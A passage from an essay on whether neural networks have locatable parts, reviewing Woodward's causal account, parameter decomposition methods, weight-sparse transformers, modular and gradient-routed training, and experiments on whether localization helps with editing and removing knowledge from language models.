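The two rotated coordinates count as different variables because an experimenter can change either while holding the other fixed. Under Woodward's original definition, we can't add the neurons to the same set, because nobody can change a rotated coordinate while holding both neurons fixed. We have to choose between the neurons and the rotated coordinates, and either choice gives a correct list of causes. Woodward also calls something a cause without qualification if it is a cause relative to at least one set. By that standard, nearly every line in the layer is a cause of the answer. This is less strange than having infinitely many parts, but it doesn't help us decide which causes to cite.

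Besides location, this view gives up the idea that relating a whole to its parts is a distinctive kind of explanation. Weinberger concludes that there is no such kind if components are merely causal intermediaries. Baumgartner and Casini make the same complaint about causal betweenness, because they want constitution to be distinct from causation. Mechanists who agree with them can still include rotated subspaces in their explanations. They can say that the layer is the constituent and that its position along a subspace is its contribution, which satisfies even the accounts that require a location.

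## Parts sought in the weights, and networks trained to keep functions in place

A layer's position along a subspace depends on the current input, but the weights stay the same across inputs, so some researchers look for a network's parts in its weights. Others change how the network is trained so that each function ends up in a few units, or in units they chose beforehand.

### Components that add up to the weights

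A network's weights together define a point in a space with one axis per weight. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose that a network's mechanisms are vectors in this space. In mechanists' terms, each vector would be a part, since it carries out only some of the network's computation. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), searches for vectors, called components, that add up to the original weights.

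The earlier example of superposition, in which two neurons represent three features, shows what such components could look like. The table gives the weights through which each feature sets the neurons' activity.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Each row of the weight table belongs to a neuron and mixes all three features, while each column belongs to one feature. One can therefore split the weights into three components, each with one column kept and zeros elsewhere. The components add up to the whole table, and when only feature 1 is present, deleting the components for the other two changes nothing. This split is possible even though no rotation can separate the features.

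APD has to find the components without knowing the features. It starts from a set of candidate vectors and repeats three steps:

1. It uses gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the network's output on a batch of inputs.
2. It adds up only the candidates that contribute most and runs the network with this sum in place of its weights.
3. It adjusts the candidates to bring the sum of all of them closer to the original weights, bring the output of step 2 closer to the original output, and make the active candidates simpler.

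Here, a component is simpler, roughly, the lower its rank. A rank-one matrix, like the connections in the low-rank brain models described earlier, computes one weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on in fixed proportions. Without some requirement that components be simple, the whole network would count as a single perfect component.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. In one, five features shared two neurons. APD found five components whose directions matched the five columns of weights almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. However, the components were about 11 percent too short, and the search was very sensitive to its settings. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers,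 the components used neurons in both layers, but more of them combined two functions than before.

### From toy networks to a small language model

Each APD component can take up as much memory as the whole network, so the method is impractical for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computing power and memory and is less sensitive to hyperparameters. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this version uses rank-one components and learns to predict which of them matter for each input, whereas APD kept a fixed number.

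*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest successor, which adds a stricter test of which pieces a network needs. Suppose two pieces always push the output by equal amounts in opposite directions. Deleting both has no effect, so a method that only deletes all the apparently idle pieces together would classify both as idle. The new method counts both as important, because it requires that deleting idle pieces in any combination, even partially, preserve the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples some at random and uses gradients to search for the most damaging ones.

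Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed the search up to 38,912 rank-one pieces, and it used about 10,000 in total and an average of 205 at each token. Many had a recognisable function, such as one that responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another that responds to words such as "and" and "but".

The pieces also extend across attention heads, which had seemed good candidates for parts because each head averages with its own weights. Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights. Both pieces were strongest in that head but extended into others, and removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them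 strongly. Treating each head as a part would therefore have divided one operation among several parts.

The decomposition is far from exact. Running the model with only the pieces marked as important raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The pieces marked as unimportant also have some effect. A short search for damaging combinations of them changed the model's predictions moderately, and a search eight times as long ruined the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches is not necessarily desirable, but their argument leaves open how much resistance a genuine part should have.

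### Whether a weight component is a part

A weight component stays in the network when the network isn't using it, just as a heart valve stays in the heart between beats, so it is more like an ordinary part than an activation pattern is. On Kaiser's account, a pattern that the network isn't currently producing is not a component.

Weight components also bear on the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who thought it made no sense to ask which of a network's stored propositions caused an answer. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. They contend that a single vector in weight space would encode this fact, and that deleting the vector would change the output only when the network uses the fact. If so, a network could gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest, even if every weight helped to store many beliefs.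 But the claim about beliefs remains a conjecture, because the experiments on toy networks isolated simple functions, not propositions.

However, the network keeps only one number for each weight. If a weight of 0.7 belongs to two components, the network does not record that 0.5 of it belongs to one and 0.2 to the other. The division depends on the criteria of the search, much as the choice of axes does in distributed alignment search. Somewhat reassuringly, the search used about the same number of pieces when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed it up to eight times as many, whereas features in sparse dictionaries of activity kept splitting into finer ones as the dictionaries grew. The stable number of pieces helps with the sixth condition on the checklist for parts, because the researcher's choice of dictionary size no longer determines how finely the network divides. Bushnaq and colleagues still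 say that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Weight components can be even harder to locate than subspaces. A subspace belongs to one layer, while the sky-is-blue component would extend over several. Braun and colleagues don't want their method to favour components based on how many layers they span, and they count APD's slight bias towards fewer layers as a defect. Each rank-one piece in the language model belongs to a single weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues can cluster these pieces into larger components but rarely needed to, so their results provide little evidence about whether a language model's parts span layers.

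### Networks with few connections

A different response is to train networks in which single weights and neurons are already good parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections makes it hard for a network to spread a variable over many neurons.

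They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other unit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python code equally well overall. Removing a circuit from the model severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

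The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines which mark the model writes. One could draw these parts on a diagram and say what each does, as with the parts of a heart.

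Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This mechanism led to the surprising prediction that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did similarly capable dense models. A lookup table could not yield correct predictions like this for unfamiliar inputs.

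Gao and colleagues report that sparse models with this locality need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also made it less capable, although larger models improved the trade-off. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they expect such models will never match the efficiency of dense ones.

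Sparsity makes only some weights intelligible. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters, and tested the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, 15 percent of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed. In another sparse model 9.6 percent did, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same design. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, so even the weights that passed are only partly explained.

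To apply sparse circuits to a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that convert each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A variable that has its own channel in one network can thus correspond to a pattern of activity in another. How local a variable is seems to depend on the network's training as well as the task.

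### Keeping functions near one another

Sparse training limits the number of connections but not their length, which has no meaning in an ordinary artificial network. In a brain, a longer connection uses more space and energy and delays the signal. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitate this with brain-inspired modular training. They give each neuron a position, for example on a plane, and add a penalty to the training loss for each connection, equal to its length times the size of its weight. During training, the method also swaps neurons' positions when this shortens the connections.

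Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, report that this training reduces performance only slightly, but that researchers have shown this only on small tasks. They also point out that the neurons' positions are arbitrary. The network would compute the same answers if its diagram showed every neuron somewhere else.

Seet and colleagues would therefore build locality into the hardware, using nodes that exchange less information but can each do more. They borrow the mechanists' vocabulary and hold that a system is more interpretable the more it supports localization. They argue mainly by analogy with decision trees, which people can follow because each step depends on one feature. They do not test a network on such hardware. Complexity could also end up inside the more powerful nodes, so they would penalise complicated interactions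 there too.

### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing lets researchers decide which units learn from which data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) leave the network's forward computation unchanged but block some of the gradients that would normally adjust its weights. In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstructed the images from it. Cloud and colleagues let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the rest. They also penalised activity in the code to encourage the halves to specialise. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

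They also trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that, in its middle layers, examples of the word "California" could affect only what the model writes to the first entry of the residual stream. That entry also came to represent related words they had not routed there, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento". They could make the model write about California by adding a number to that entry. But one could still rotate the finished model's residual stream without changing its answers, so the entry is a convenient place to find the variable, but the computation doesn't require the variable to be there.

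### Whether location helps with editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing what a model believes requires finding where it stores the belief. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located each fact by causal tracing. For example, a model asked which city the Space Needle is in gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the building's name lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activity in a few adjacent layers, and if "Seattle" becomes likely again, those layers carry the information.

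Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of various layers to make the model give a false answer. At the layer usually chosen for editing, edits were slightly less successful when tracing results were stronger (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent, so knowing where tracing located a fact was practically useless for deciding where to edit it.

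This could be a fault of the tracing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing tends to pick out components that extract an answer and miss those that look up the fact, so edits based on it are less robust. If so, better localization would still help with editing.

As the experiments on facts in GPT-2 XL suggested, successful editing is also poor evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) first chose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model because probes could read truthfulness from them. The best edit they could find at these heads made the model about as truthful as retraining that could alter every head. But edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. Editing a single head also worked as well for 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads, none of which was easy to read truthfulness from.

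Researchers may therefore be able to read a variable in one place, change the answer by altering activity in another, and change it by altering weights in a third. An edit only has to override a signal somewhere on its way to the output, and there may be many places where it can do so. Removing knowledge is harder, because any copy left elsewhere can still produce the answer.

### Whether location helps with removal

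Training for locality has worked most clearly as a way to remove knowledge from a model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For articles clearly about other things, they switched those weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Afterwards they deleted the reserved weights. The method needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects.

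They then retrained the model on biology to see how quickly the knowledge returned. The model needed 92 million tokens to recover, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects such as medicine and chemistry. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million, which suggests that the procedure had hidden much of the knowledge instead of removing it.

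This approach requires training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead moved knowledge within already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. They added new experts, trained the router to send text about dangerous biology to them, and let training on that text change only the new experts and the router. They used general text to train the original experts to work without the new ones. Deleting the new experts from the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model lowered its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points, while its score on a test of general knowledge changed by less than 3 points.

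Some hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts and in weights that all of them share, so Jin and colleagues finished with a light round of ordinary unlearning, which lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 32.4 percent. Further training on 250 million tokens raised it to 42.8 percent. The same training raised the best model that had undergone only ordinary unlearning from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2.
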